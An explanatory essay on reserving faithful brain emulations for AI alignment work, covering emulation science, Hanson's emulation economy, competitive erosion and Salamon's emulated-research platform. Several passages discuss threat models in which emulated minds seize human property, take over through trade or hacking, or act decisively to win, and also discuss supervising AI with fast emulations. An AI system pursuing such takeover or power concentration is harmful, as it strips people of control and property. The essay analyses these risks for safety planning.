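# Reserving faithful brain emulations for AI alignment work when cheaper emulations compete

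## Brain emulation, competition and the proposed restriction

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology in which engineers would scan a person's brain in fine detail and build a computer model of it, called an *emulation*, that would think and act as that person would. The idea has a following in AI safety because of the alignment problem, which is how to get AI systems to pursue the aims people intend, even when the systems are more capable than the people checking them. Some writers propose running a few emulations of trusted researchers, much faster than a human thinks, to solve that problem or to oversee AI in the meantime. They would keep emulations out of the ordinary economy, where cheaper and less human versions would probably crowd out the faithful ones, but it is far from clear that anyone could enforce this restriction.

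### What an emulation has to copy

The field takes much of its vocabulary from Sandberg and Bostrom's *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a technical roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. A simulation, in their usage, matches what a system does from the outside. An emulation matches it by reproducing the internal causes, at some suitable level of detail. They also give a formal version. Let a brain have a state x(t) that moves forward by a rule f under inputs I, and let g turn the state into outputs:

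x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A computer model with its own state X, rule F and output function G *simulates* the brain if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It *emulates* the brain if F is also the same as the brain's rule f, allowing for a relabelling of the states. This standard is too strict, since brains are probably chaotic and two copies that start with a tiny difference will drift apart. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation then does something the original might well have done, though not always what the original did.

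*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would find the memory or report that it has none.

Making an emulation requires knowing the state of a particular brain and the local rules by which neurons compute and change, but not a theory of how brains produce thought. To capture a brain's state with present methods, researchers chemically fix a dead brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick, image each slice and trace every neuron through the stack. This yields a wiring map, or *connectome*. The local rules describe how a cell responds to its inputs and how use strengthens or weakens a connection.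 Researchers learn these rules largely by recording and stimulating living brains. It is hard to map the wiring and study the activity of the same animal's brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues call datasets that join structure and function from the same individual exceptionally rare.

If both tasks succeed, the person's mental state is a file, which makes the economics of emulation unusual. With enough hardware, an operator can make a thousand copies of one researcher within hours. They can save the file regularly, so that an accident loses only the time since the last save. If a copy becomes exhausted, or someone persuades it to change its views, they can reset it to an earlier save. They can also run it on faster hardware. At a *speed-up* of 100, an emulation lives through a little over eight years of *subjective time*, or time as it experiences it, in one calendar month.

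### Fidelity over seconds and over years

That last figure affects what "faithful" has to mean. A model can be right about the next few seconds of brain activity and wrong about next week, because different mechanisms are involved. Activity over milliseconds and seconds depends mostly on electrical signals and quick chemical changes at the synapse. A memory that lasts for days depends on slower molecular processes, in which cells switch on genes, make new proteins, and grow or remove connections. A model that leaves these out may answer a question correctly but have no way to learn from the answer. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models by the timescale of their learning, from no learning at all through seconds and days up to years. Their top grade for plasticity, the capacity of connections to change, requires a model to include the growth and pruning of connections.

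A *high-fidelity emulation* is one that keeps the person's values, judgement and ability to learn over months and years of subjective time. A researcher running at 100 times normal speed has to keep these traits for about eight subjective years to be useful for one calendar month.

*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, a post in the newsletter Preserving Hope, compares simulation with emulation. A weather simulation gets worse the further ahead it runs, because its approximations are coarser than real weather. A program that emulates an old games console on a laptop does not get worse, because it reproduces the logic of the console's hardware. On this view, an emulation that copies a brain's mechanisms down to the necessary level is guaranteed to reproduce its behaviour. But nobody knows what the necessary level is for a brain. Jeffrey Brown, who works on brain wiring at MIT, says in the McGovern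 Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that scientists have no consensus on what "good enough" means. Until they do, nobody can specify the model to which the guarantee would apply.

### Why a copy might start out aligned

Developers of *machine-trained AI* (AI made by training on data, such as today's language models) have to instil good aims and then find out whether they succeeded. A faithful copy of a decent person would already have that person's conscience and common sense, and colleagues who knew the original could judge the copy much as they judge each other. Zanichelli and colleagues list easier alignment as one of several motives for work on brain emulation.

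The argument depends on many assumptions. The working parts of a brain must be computable, which Chalmers (2014), in *Mind Uploading*, assumes for the sake of discussion and calls a substantive claim. Copying must also preserve values along with skills, and it might preserve one without the other. Dopamine and similar chemicals can make the same circuit behave quite differently, as Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), a Russian review of the fly work, points out. An error in copying their effects might leave a researcher's mathematical ability intact but alter their temper or scruples. The person must also be decent to begin with, and their friends may be wrong about that. Finally, the person must stay decent while living a hundred times faster than everyone they love, among copies of themselves, under an operator who can reset them. No human has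 lived under those conditions, and this assumption seems the weakest, since even perfect copying would not ensure it.

This argument depends on how emulations behave, but whether anyone may treat them this way depends greatly on whether they are conscious. Chalmers imagines tiny devices replacing a brain's neurons one by one with parts that do exactly the same job, so that behaviour never changes. Consciousness would then either vanish when a single neuron was replaced, fade without the person noticing, or remain. He thinks the last is by far the most plausible, and infers that a full emulation would be conscious too, though he is unsure whether it would be the same person as the original. If he is right about consciousness, an operator who resets a copy erases part of somebody's life.

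### The restriction and its rivals

The proposal to reserve emulations for safety work, *the restriction* for short, comes to three rules:

1. A project emulates only a few people, whom it picks for character as well as ability, and keeps them at high fidelity.
2. Those emulations work on alignment or on overseeing AI, and on nothing else.
3. Nobody else runs rival emulations.

Most of the difficulty comes from the ban on rival emulations. A project could impose on itself the rules about people and work, but the ban has to bind everyone else.

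Some of the pressure would come from other emulations. A *simplified emulation* has detail removed to make it cheaper to run. A *modified emulation* has been deliberately altered to work harder, obey more or want less. Both require a brain scan and knowledge of how neurons update, so a project that guards its scans and methods has some control over them. But the project also creates the danger, because its success proves that emulation can work and leaves something worth stealing.

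Machine-trained AI is also a rival, but it already exists and needs no brain scan. A ban on rival emulations would not cover it, so the restriction would need to be paired with another measure, such as a *moratorium* (an enforced worldwide halt to building more capable AI). Without such a measure, the faithful emulations would have to arrive early enough and think fast enough to stay ahead of machine-trained AI.

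The boundary between brain emulations and machine-trained AI can blur. In November 2026 Stanford University announced a project to build a "digital twin" of the human brain. According to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026), the team intends to train an AI model on about 14,000 hours of brain imaging from roughly 100 people. Magnetic resonance imaging, one of its two methods, cannot pick out single neurons, and the data do not come from a single brain. The product would be a machine-trained AI whose training data come from brains. Anyone drafting a law against unlicensed emulations would have to specify whether it covers such a model.

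### Where emulation stands in late 2026

In *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), Maximilian Schons considers the minimum for a brain emulation to be a wiring diagram, certain non-neuronal cells and hormone-like signals, accurate neural activity, and wiring that changes with use. No model of any animal yet has all of these. Most of the figures below come from this essay or from the 2025 report, which Schons led. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* is the source for the newer fly map, and Рамблер's *Ученые воспроизвели кору головного мозга на компьютере* is the source for the mouse simulation, which ran on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku in late 2025.

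| Animal | Neurons | Wiring map | Most neurons recorded at once | Furthest model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | 302 | About ten complete maps | About half, for minutes | Basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 in the brain | Female brain (2024); male brain and nerve cord, over 166,000 neurons (2026) | Tens of thousands | Feeding and grooming circuits |
| Mouse | About 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About one million | Cortex simulation with 9 to 10 million neurons |
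| Human | About 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre, with 104 neurons fully proofread | Tiny clinical samples | All neurons, with guessed wiring, at 1/120 of real speed |

Biologists have had the worm's wiring diagram since 1986 but still cannot emulate the worm. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT's McGovern Institute, concludes that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information. Schons agrees that data are lacking but attributes the shortage to the worm's movement. A crawling worm swings its head by nearly twice its own width every second, and no current algorithm can follow the neurons. He therefore considers the failure to emulate the worm weak evidence about larger brains. His explanation is plausible, but it will remain unproven until someone succeeds with a fish or a fly.

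The human row is easy to misread in the other direction. In 2024 a team at Fudan University simulated 86 billion neurons on 14,000 graphics processors. The run covered about five minutes of brain time, which takes ten hours at the speed the simulation ran. The team extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan of one author's brain. The run showed that a supercomputer can simulate that many simple neurons, which is far short of emulating a person.

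### The Eon Systems fly

On 7 March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco startup, released a video of a virtual fly that walked, cleaned itself and ate. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, then wrote, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." The company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), makes much more modest claims.

The brain in the video is a model that Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, and colleagues published in 2024. It uses the fly's real wiring, applies the same simple equation to every neuron, and sets the strength of each connection by counting synapses. According to Троицкий вариант — Наука, researchers could check 164 of the model's predictions against real flies, all about feeding or grooming the antennae, and 91% were correct. That is a respectable result for so crude a model, but it doesn't measure how much of a fly the model reproduces.

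Eon connected this brain to an existing virtual body in a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activates the matching sensory neurons, and activity spreads through the brain's wiring. The program then reads a few of the neurons that carry commands from brain to body (a real fly has more than a thousand) and uses them to steer controllers already trained to imitate a fly's movements. Eon's engineers chose by hand how much a given neuron should affect, for example, turning speed. They write that the visual activity on display barely influenced behaviour, and that learning, plasticity and internal states were largely missing.

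So the walking came from the body software. Preserving Hope observes that a short script (groom if dusty, feed if there is sugar, otherwise walk) could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same. Bing Wen Brunton's group at the University of Washington showed this experimentally in *The digital sphinx*. They attached a network based on the worm's wiring to a virtual fly body and trained another network to connect the two, and the virtual fly walked. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network might work just as well.

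Peer reviewers for the journal *eLife* thought the criticism of Eon was well justified but said the sphinx work also lacked adequate controls. Its makers had not tried a random or shuffled network, and one reviewer noted that worm circuits do generate rhythms, which might have contributed to the gait. These objections complicate the sphinx result but don't support Eon's claim about the fly. Shiu conceded to The Transmitter that Eon's fly was not a full copy. Kenneth Hayworth, an adviser to the company, said he had warned it not to announce an uploaded fly without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*. By mid-October Eon had not published a peer-reviewed paper on the work.

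The episode matters for the restriction because someone would have to certify that an emulation is faithful. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that lifelike behaviour cannot show this. An examiner has to compare the model's internal activity with the living brain's and check whether the model carries one individual's memories. Behaviour would be even more misleading with human emulations. A language model could produce an emulation's conversation, as the walking controller produced the fly's leg movements, and an interviewer might never notice.

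### Costs and dates

Schons thinks a well-validated model of a brain with under a million neurons could come within three to eight years, given about $100 million. If that works, he guesses that a convincing mouse emulation could follow in the 2030s for roughly $1 billion, and the first human emulation by the late 2040s for tens of billions. But he thinks costs could easily be ten times higher, and that the mouse could take ten more years and the human 20 to 50 more, which would push the human date towards the end of the century. Schons sees a path to the next step, a complete mouse wiring map, in about five years, while the McGovern Institute cites estimates of 10 to 15. For a human map to cost $1 billion, the price per neuron would have to fall to one cent, from about $100 for small animals today.

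Schons doubts that AI will shorten all this very much, because the slow steps involve handling tissue. There is a little evidence against him. In December 2026, IT之家's *Claude Opus 5 接入活体小鼠脑电信号，三晚构建出数字孪生体* reported that the startup Exin had connected Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 to a live mouse for three nights. The model chose what the mouse saw and heard, predicted the response, checked the result and revised its predictions. It completed 2,185 trials on the third night. Exin's founder says that predicting single events and responses to new stimuli remains hard. The result is a simulation by Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, but an AI did run part of the laboratory work.

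Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, because researchers will have to pool data from many brains. He thinks copying a particular individual's memories and personality is a further, more speculative step. This complicates the restriction, because the case for alignment by copying depends on choosing a particular person whose decency others have had years to observe, and a generic emulation has no such record. If Schons has the order right, emulations that could compete for ordinary work will exist before the trustworthy ones do. He took up the subject mainly out of concern about advanced AI, and says he is now less certain that emulation will help, given how fast AI is advancing.

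## An open market in emulated workers

If emulations good enough for ordinary jobs arrive and nobody restricts them, employers will want to copy them. In the futurist magazine Extropy (1994), Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, worked out what would follow. He thought the result could leave almost everyone better off. People who favour the restriction mostly accept his economics but dislike the outcome he predicted.

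### Copying until wages fall

Hanson supposed that writing human-level AI from scratch would be one of the hardest design tasks people ever attempt. In that case, computers as powerful as a brain would exist before anyone knew how to program them to think, and human labour would stay valuable. Emulation, which he compared to moving old software onto a new machine, might come before such AI. Investors would pay for it because an emulation could hold a job and earn a wage.

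His main example is an emulated contract lawyer whom somebody offers to copy. Suppose she doesn't care either way about having copies of herself around. She agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living, even if it starts out in debt for its own hardware. Write w for the wage a copy can earn, m for the lowest income she would accept on its behalf, and r for the repayments on the hardware. (The symbols are not Hanson's, but the reasoning is.) She agrees as long as

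w ≥ m + r

Each copy adds a lawyer to the market and lowers w, and she keeps making copies until w falls to m + r. Other lawyers' wages fall too, even if they want more than she does or refuse to make copies. A few willing lawyers are enough to cause this, as long as there are too many of them to collude, and the one who will accept the least sets the wage for the profession. Her copies would make up a large share of all contract lawyers.

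If no emulation were trained in a trade, one copy could learn the job on borrowed money, and its backers could then copy the trained version. Hanson expected some delay because early emulations would lack good bodies, so programmers would lose their jobs before janitors did, and because people learn most jobs by working alongside others, which takes time.

Hanson then let m change. Investors who want their loans repaid will look for capable people willing to live on very little. A copy starts with the same values as its original, so the outlook of those few people spreads as fast as factories can build hardware. Hanson expected emulations to drop the "frills" but not to become as poor as possible. They would keep whatever spending improved their work in the long run, because a lineage that wore itself out would lose money.

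In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) expects almost all wages to lie within about a factor of four of the cost of the hardware and utilities needed to run an emulation, once companies have scanned 1,000 people and found 1,000 useful small changes to make to their minds.

He also expects the economy to double every few weeks. A factory today can make machines equivalent to its own in one to three months, according to a passage quoted in Scott Alexander's *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016). The supply of workers can't grow that fast, because people take about twenty years to raise. Factories could produce emulated workers as fast as they produce machines.

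Bryan Caplan, another economist at George Mason, calls monthly doubling the book's craziest claim in Bet On It's *The Age of Em*, a written exchange with Hanson. He says zoning rules alone could prevent such growth, and that the faster an economy grows, the more bottlenecks it meets. He thinks one in a million would be a generous estimate of the chance of monthly doubling, even if emulations appear. Hanson replies that people could have made the same objection to farming and industry. Caplan's doubts seem reasonable, though one in a million is a very confident estimate for an event with no close precedent. The argument about wages doesn't depend on the growth forecast, because w would fall towards m + r in a slow economy too, as long as copying is cheap.

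### Skills without the rest of the person

Hanson's lawyers are unusual but still complete people. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom imagined neuroscience advancing until firms could isolate the parts of an emulated mind that do particular jobs, standardise them, and connect them to parts from other minds. An employer could then get arithmetic from one supplier and fluent prose from another. Whole human minds might be unable to compete with these assemblies, because so much of a whole mind does nothing for the employer. If consciousness depends on how a whole mind is organised, it might disappear too, and the economy could become ever more intelligent and productive without containing anyone who benefits.

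Even if consciousness survived, Bostrom thought enjoyment might not. Perhaps people play, joke and make music partly because doing so has long shown their abilities to mates and allies. An employer who can test a copy directly doesn't need these displays. The most productive minds might do nothing but dull work, and Bostrom saw no law of evolution that would stop them from taking over.

In this process, called *competitive erosion*, a population of emulations gradually loses human traits because versions without them are cheaper or more productive. In the lawyer's inequality, a simplified emulation has a lower r, since it needs less hardware, and a modified emulation that wants less has a lower m. Both can undercut a faithful copy. Refusing to make trimmed copies doesn't help much, because the people who refuse end up with a smaller share of the population. Bostrom concluded that under some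 conditions only global coordination could prevent the loss. He discussed a *singleton*, his term for a world order in which a single decision-making agency at the top can prevent challenges to itself.

### How long erosion takes

Suppose that faithful emulations earn enough to double their numbers every 30 days. Someone then produces a trimmed version that does the same work at 10% lower cost. The same earnings now buy new copies sooner, so its numbers double every 27 days. If it starts as 1% of the population, the ratio of trimmed to faithful emulations after t days is

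R(t) = (1/99) × 2^(t/27 − t/30) = (1/99) × 2^(t/270)

The ratio of cheaper to faithful emulations doubles every 270 days. The two groups are equal in number when t = 270 × log₂ 99, about 1,790 days, or just under five years. After another 1,790 days, faithful emulations make up only 1% of the population.

A saving of 10% is a reasonable assumption. A commenter on *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson's Overcoming Bias reply to the Slate Star Codex review, argued that no company would turn down an emulation that did the same work with 10% less processing power. If its makers charged a licence fee of 5% of its wages, they would collect 5% of a whole industry's wages until someone made a better one. Many people would therefore look for such savings.

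The result is much more sensitive to some of the numbers than to others:

| Change to the example | Time until the trimmed version reaches half |
|---|---|
| None | 1,790 days |
| It costs 1% less instead of 10% less | About 19,700 days (54 years) |
| It costs half as much | About 200 days |
| It starts at 0.01% of the population | About 3,590 days |
| Both populations grow at a tenth of the speed | About 17,900 days (49 years) |
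| Faithful emulations match its cost after a year | Never: it stays at about 2.5% |
| A tax cancels its cost advantage | Never: it stays at 1% |

The starting share matters little. A law that kept out 99% of the trimmed emulations on the first day, but did nothing afterward, would delay the outcome by only about five years. Continuous enforcement would work far better. If inspectors found and shut down about 7.4% of the trimmed copies every month, their share would stop rising. But if the trimmed version cost half as much, inspectors would have to catch half of all copies every month. The outcome therefore depends on free entry, a lasting cost advantage, and no tax or policing that offsets that advantage.

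The example runs for too long to be taken literally. In 1,790 days the faithful population would double almost 60 times, making it nearly a billion billion times larger, and nobody could build enough hardware to run it. Hanson expects the whole emulation era to last only a year or two of calendar time. After two years the trimmed version would make up about 6% of the population, so on these numbers the era would end before growth alone had greatly reduced the faithful version's share.

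A hardware shortage could displace faithful emulations sooner, however. Trimmed workers would bid for existing machines, wages would fall to what those workers need, and a faithful emulation with higher costs could no longer pay its rent. It might lose its place when its contract ended, long before the five years were up.

### How much of a mind can anyone remove?

All this assumes that the trimmed version works as well as the original, which Hanson doubts. He thinks brains are too complicated for anyone to reorganise usefully at first, beyond a limited set of small changes. He expects emulations to become somewhat less inclined towards art, sex or parenting, but thinks they are unlikely to lose any major human capacity completely.

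Hanson defended this on a mailing list against Rafal Smigrodzki, who thought emulations would be fairly easy to redesign. Hanson (2016), in *Critical take on The Age of Em*, compares the task to receiving dozens of tangled financial programs from decades ago, without their source code, and having to extract a clean general-purpose system from them. Smigrodzki answered that brains are visibly modular, since an implant with a few hundred electrodes can bypass the cerebellum and spinal cord and still move a limb. Hanson replied that this one fact did not show that brains are more modular than ordinary software, which also has separable parts and is still very hard to rewrite.

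The manipulation Alexander worries about requires much less understanding of the brain. Psychiatrists can already suppress sexual desire with a high enough dose of an antidepressant, and they discovered this without a theory of the whole brain. With emulations, engineers could apply a simulated stimulant to one small region without bodily side effects, test it on thousands of identical copies, and reload any copy that went wrong. An employer who controlled a worker's reward system could make the worker never want to think about anything except the current task.

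Hanson replied that Alexander underrates how useful human habits are. He said that workers who take breaks get more done, and that the gain doesn't seem to depend much on motivation. He added that a wandering mind notices hidden problems, and that love and sex help people form working relationships. On Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias, one reader pointed out that cash machines, unlike bank clerks, have no social relationships, and that an engineer designing a part to a specification may not need them either. Another suggested that whatever lets people love a spouse also lets them feel loyal to a firm, so removing it could damage both.

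Nobody has tested any of this. Hanson argues persuasively that crude cuts would often backfire, but his argument covers only traits that earn back their cost, and copying makes some of those unnecessary. Alexander describes a surgeon who sleeps well once. The hospital saves that rested state, runs it for a day of operations, deletes the tired copy and starts again from the save. The surgeon still needs sleep but only had to sleep once. Hanson estimates that such short-lived copies cut costs by a factor of two or three, though the copies retain nothing they learn from the work. That saving is far bigger than the 10% in the example and requires no trimming. The method would not suit long research projects, but many other jobs carry over little from one day to the next.

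Employers can also change the population by choosing whom to copy. Slate Star Codex observes that if 99% of people would find some way of working horrifying, employers can copy the other 1%. Such selection would probably remove much of the leisure and play from emulated life quite early. But employers can only select from the range of existing people, and if Chalmers is right that faithful copies are conscious, the selected workaholics would be conscious too. An economy without conscious workers would require the deeper redesign that Hanson considers so difficult. Of the two losses Bostrom describes, the loss of consciousness therefore seems much less likely than the loss of leisure and play, at least while engineers understand brains as poorly as Hanson assumes.

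### The case for letting emulations spread

Hanson accepts that emulations will mostly be poor and will work most of the time, perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. But he thinks they would have good lives, because a worker in a virtual world can have a beautiful home for almost nothing and never has to feel hunger or physical pain. He also says that productive people tend to be happier, so a world with enormous numbers of productive emulations does well if judged, as a utilitarian would, by how many creatures find their lives worth living. Alexander objected that minds absorbed in work would hardly be worth having. Hanson answered that people today admire workaholics, and that Alexander is one himself, since he writes very long essays on top of a full-time job in psychiatry.

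Alexander concedes that this world is hard to fault on utilitarian grounds. But he argues that people are entitled to defend their own values, even provincial ones, and that approving in advance of whatever values prevail in the future is a strange form of open-mindedness.

Caplan disputes the forecast that emulated workers would be happy. Hanson expects little slavery, partly because low wages leave owners little to gain from it, and he thinks threats of pain motivate only routine work. Caplan answers with the Soviet nuclear programme, whose scientists did brilliant work under threat of death because they couldn't quit. Threats work badly when an overseer doesn't know how much a worker can do, but an overseer with a thousand copies of the same worker would know very well. Caplan is probably right that copying makes coercion more effective, which weakens the claim that emulated workers would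 be glad to exist.

Biological humans would live off their property. In the 1994 article, Hanson reasons that if most people own a diversified share of the economy, including firms that lend to emulations, their investments will gain more than their wages lose. But emulations might take the property. Caplan calculates that if each generation of emulations has a 0.5% chance of doing so, and a calendar year contains about a hundred generations, humans have around a 40% chance of losing everything within a year. This calculation treats each generation as an independent risk, so it overstates the total risk if the main danger lies in the first few generations. Hanson hopes that shared laws and financial systems would protect humans, as they protect retirees today, but he offers no guarantee. Scientific American's *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?* is more pessimistic, and suggests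 that some of the research leading to emulation may eventually need to be restricted.

Hanson had argued in Extropy against banning emulations. He reasoned that without a world government, some country would develop them anyway, and even with one, people might run them in secret. He preferred to tax emulations and compensate those who lose out. He also wanted emulations to live, work and trade under the same institutions as everyone else, because groups that a society keeps apart are more likely to rebel.

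All of this assumes, as *The Age of Em* does, that other AI will be less than halfway to human abilities when emulations arrive. That looks much less plausible now, because machine-trained AI has advanced much faster than the book assumed since 2016, while human emulation is still decades away by Schons's estimates. In a later Overcoming Bias post, *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, Hanson argues that his scenario stays relevant even if emulations earn only 10% of world income. He may be right, but machine-trained AI would also push down w. If w fell below m + r for every kind of emulation, trimmed emulations would go out of business along with faithful ones, and banning the trimmed ones would achieve very little.

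### Competing emulations and concentrated power

Cole Wyeth's *Alignment as uploading with more steps* (2025) approaches emulation as a way to make AI safe, and describes a future of competing emulations as "a world I would actually want to live in". Wyeth starts from the premise that a fast emulation of a person would usually care about the original, which would make it a smarter agent aligned with a slower one. He suspects there may be no other way to get such an agent. Since brain scanning is far off, he proposes training a network from scratch to imitate one person, using recordings of that person's brain as well as their behaviour. He admits that this would almost certainly be less efficient than building ordinary AI, and that an emulation left to itself would drift away from its original over time. He would prefer to pause the more dangerous kinds of AI research and let the emulations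 work on the remaining problems.

A commenter feared that in such a future people could fill private servers with emulations and do anything they liked to them without anyone knowing. Governments might not protect the emulations for long, since democracies are stable partly because citizens could rise up, and minds on someone else's server could not. The commenter argued that large differences in power have led to abuse throughout history, and that emulation would allow larger differences than ever. Wyeth thought nobody could predict such a society in that much detail. He hoped that early emulations would shape its laws and culture, and he expected a great deal of planning once the technology came close.

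Another commenter asked which would win, a company that uses only faithful emulations or one that builds minds with a working memory of a million items and no concern for staying human. Wyeth suggested that the first could win if regulators shut down the second, if emulations learned to improve themselves with almost no loss of alignment, or if a small team of early emulations took some decisive action. The suggestion about regulators is close to the restriction's own ban on rivals, so even Wyeth, who welcomes competition among emulations, seems to want someone to limit what may compete.

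The commenters also disagreed with Wyeth about whom to emulate first. He would emulate more than ten people, and eventually perhaps everyone, so that if a few proved dangerous the rest could band together against them. One critic thought that emulating a few carefully selected candidates might be acceptable but called it "a lot scarier" than a long pause on AI, because power corrupts. Selection would also cause political trouble, since philosophically competent candidates, for instance, would be far more likely than the public to be atheists.

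This criticism applies to the restriction. A working ban would greatly reduce the danger from private servers, because there would be few emulations to abuse. But it would widen the gap in power between whoever controls the permitted emulations and everyone else. In an open market, an employer with a thousand fast copies faces rivals with copies of their own. Under the restriction, one project could have the only human minds running at a hundred times normal speed, and the law would stop anyone from building a rival. Wyeth's safeguard would be weak there too, because an operator who can reset emulations and choose which ones to copy can decide any vote among them.

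The open market would not spread power very evenly either. Hanson thought billions of copies of the first few dozen people emulated might fill almost all jobs. But those copies would work for competing firms, and no single office could reset them all.

Hanson's argument against delay weakens the case for the restriction. Computers keep getting cheaper during a ban, so when it ends or fails, whoever already has tested emulations can run far more of them, at far higher speeds, than the pioneers of an early open market could have. A restriction that collapsed after ten years might therefore give a few people more power than if nobody had tried it. The restriction's designers would have to decide in advance who controls the project, who can stop it, and how other people get access once the alignment work is done. They could divide control among several independent operators who inspect one another,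 but each additional operator would create another place where someone could steal a copy.

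## Emulated researchers as a temporary platform for building safe AI

Hanson expects the age of emulations to end within a year or two. Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman also thought it would be short. In talks between about 2009 and 2011, they proposed using emulated researchers as a platform for AI development. The arrangement would be deliberately temporary, but it might be a safer setting for building human-level AI than an ordinary laboratory.

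### Why emulation would not last

Salamon's talk *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI* argues that a world with emulations would soon turn into something else. If human researchers can design human-level AI, emulated researchers can design it faster. They could also alter themselves. A brain is as tangled as badly written software, but evolution still improved it through variation and selection. Engineers could similarly test changes to an emulated brain or its education, then copy any successful version onto every available machine. A clan of copies of one person might take over through trade or hacking, and competition might erode human values, as Bostrom had warned.

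Salamon (2011), in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, names four conditions in which the world could settle permanently: human extinction, totalitarian rule, explosive growth of machine intelligence that people control, and explosive growth that they don't. Neither the present world nor one with emulations is stable, so she compares them as starting points and thinks that passing through emulation probably improves the chance of a controlled outcome. She reports that the vast majority of people at a 2009 workshop agreed with her in an informal poll. The poll is weak evidence because the workshop was part of the Singularity Summit, a conference on advanced AI whose audience was hardly neutral.

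Her proposal is less demanding than the restriction because it only requires one project to stay ahead of its rivals until it has built safe AI, whereas the restriction requires policing emulations indefinitely.

### Choosing and testing the team

Emulations would be people, and psychologists already know a lot about people, so a project could begin choosing candidates years before anyone could scan them. The makers of a new kind of AI, by contrast, can't study its character until it exists. The project could also plan the institution in which the emulations would work. Salamon's abstract suggests using mechanism design, the branch of economics that studies how to write rules so that people serve their own interests by doing what the organisation needs. For example, a laboratory might reward one group of copies for finding faults in another group's safety proofs.

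Testing would become much more powerful once a scan worked. An ordinary candidate remembers an honesty test and is on guard the next time, but engineers could start an emulation from the same saved file before every test, so that each one seemed to be the first. If a candidate would take a bribe in 2% of situations of a certain kind, a single test would probably miss this, but 200 independent tests would have about a 98% chance of catching it (1 − 0.98²⁰⁰). The project could then give each person a narrow role suited to their test results.

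Salamon illustrated this with a picture of the Panopticon, a prison designed so a guard can watch any inmate at any time, and acknowledged that moral objections might prevent it. One obvious objection follows from Chalmers's view that emulations would be conscious.

This method works better for sudden temptations than for slow changes of character. To find out what a candidate is like after a century of work, the project has to run the candidate for a subjective century, which takes about 37 days at a speed-up of 1,000. A project with a few years available has time for that. But checking that someone stays trustworthy for 4,000 subjective years would take four calendar years. The project would have to run that check alongside the real work, and by the time the check revealed a problem, the working copies would be as old as the test copy.

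### Computers that seem slower

Speed would also help the team supervise the AI it built. An emulation running 1,000 times faster than a human would have nearly 42 subjective days to study each hour of the AI's activity before the next hour ended. A hundred copies could divide the record. The advantage would shrink if the AI also got faster, but ordinary human supervisors would be far worse off.

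Salamon's most unusual argument is that faster chips make it easier to build AI without understanding it, because programmers can try huge numbers of designs and keep whatever works. She quotes a joke law from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a well-known writer on AI risk, that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world falls by one point every 18 months.

For emulations this trend would stop. Suppose a computer performs C operations per second, and an emulation needs c operations to live through one second of subjective time. Running on that computer, the emulation has a speed-up of C/c. Give it a second, identical computer for experiments. During one subjective second, the experimental machine performs

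C ÷ (C/c) = c operations

C cancels out. If chips become ten times faster, the researcher also thinks ten times faster, so the experimental machine seems no quicker to them. Such a team has a lot of thinking time for each unit of computing, so it has good reason to work out why a design is safe before running it.

The argument addresses only the risk from the emulations' own experiments. A rival company with biological staff still benefits fully from faster chips, so the emulated team needs enough lead time to finish before such a rival succeeds.

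### From 4,000 years to 78

Salamon took her figure for the lead from nuclear history, in which the United States had the atomic bomb four years before the next country. Write L for the lead in calendar years and s for the speed-up. The project then has

T = s × L = 1,000 × 4 = 4,000 subjective years

in which to design safety measures. This assumes that all its work gets 1,000 times faster. The researchers' thinking would, but a chip factory would not, and neither would a discussion with the biological people who are supposed to be in charge.

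Let p be the share of the work that has to run at ordinary speed, measured by how long it would take a biological team. A task that would take that team a year now takes p + (1 − p)/s years, so the overall speed-up is

S = 1 / (p + (1 − p)/s)

Computer engineers use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole program. If 5% of the work runs at ordinary speed, then

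S = 1 / (0.05 + 0.95/1,000) ≈ 19.6

A four-year lead now yields about 78.5 years' worth of research. The emulations could still live through 4,000 subjective years, but they would spend most of that time waiting unless their operators paused them.

| Share of work at ordinary speed | Speed-up of 100 | Speed-up of 1,000 | Speed-up of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 years | 4,000 years | 400,000 years |
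| 0.1% | 364 years | 2,001 years | 3,960 years |
| 1% | 201 years | 364 years | 400 years |
| 5% | 67 years | 78.5 years | 80 years |
| 20% | 19 years | 20 years | 20 years |

*Research completed during a four-year lead, in years of work by a biological team of the same size and ability.*

If a twentieth of the work stays slow, making the emulations 100 times faster gives 67 years of research, and making them another thousand times faster adds only 13. The project would gain much more by reducing the slow share.

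Thinking while the experiments run doesn't help much either, because the slow 5% of the work still takes as long as before, which limits the overall speed-up to a factor of 20. Running ten slow experiments side by side would help more. It would cut their time from 5% of the original total to 0.5%, and the four years would yield about 670 years' worth of work. But researchers often need one result before they can choose the next experiment, so they can't run everything at once.

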